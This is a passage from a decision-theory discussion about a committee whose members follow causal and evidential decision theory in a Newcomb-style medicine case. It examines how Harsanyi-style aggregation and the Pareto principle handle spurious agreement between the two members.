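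The problem returns if the parties' values also differ, as one can show with a short argument like Mongin's. Suppose the causal party values each dose at 1, while the evidential party thinks the medicine is harmful and values each dose at −1. The causal party wants to take both boxes because that adds a dose. The evidential party also wants to take both, because two-boxing is a sign that the closed box is empty, so it expects 1.1 doses instead of the 9.9 it would expect if it took only the closed box. Their agreement is as spurious as the duellists', because they would disagree about what to do if they both followed CDT or both followed EDT.

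In choices that nobody has predicted, CDT and EDT use the same probabilities, so Harsanyi's theorem can supply a joint value for each outcome. With equal weights, the parties' values cancel, so every outcome in this case has a joint value of zero. Both parties prefer two-boxing, but a joint rule that calculates expected value from these joint values must rank the options equally, whichever theory it follows and whatever probabilities it uses. The same result would follow with other positive weights if one party disliked the medicine correspondingly more or less.

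Adding up each party's own expected value would still satisfy the Pareto principle. With equal weights, two-boxing scores 4.9 units higher (half of 1 plus half of 8.8). But the committee would then strongly prefer one option to another even though it considered all their possible outcomes equally good. It could instead adapt the no-betting test and count the parties' agreement only if they would still agree when both used the same decision theory. It could then disregard the agreement about the harmful medicine, but it would have to decide which theory to use for the joint values.
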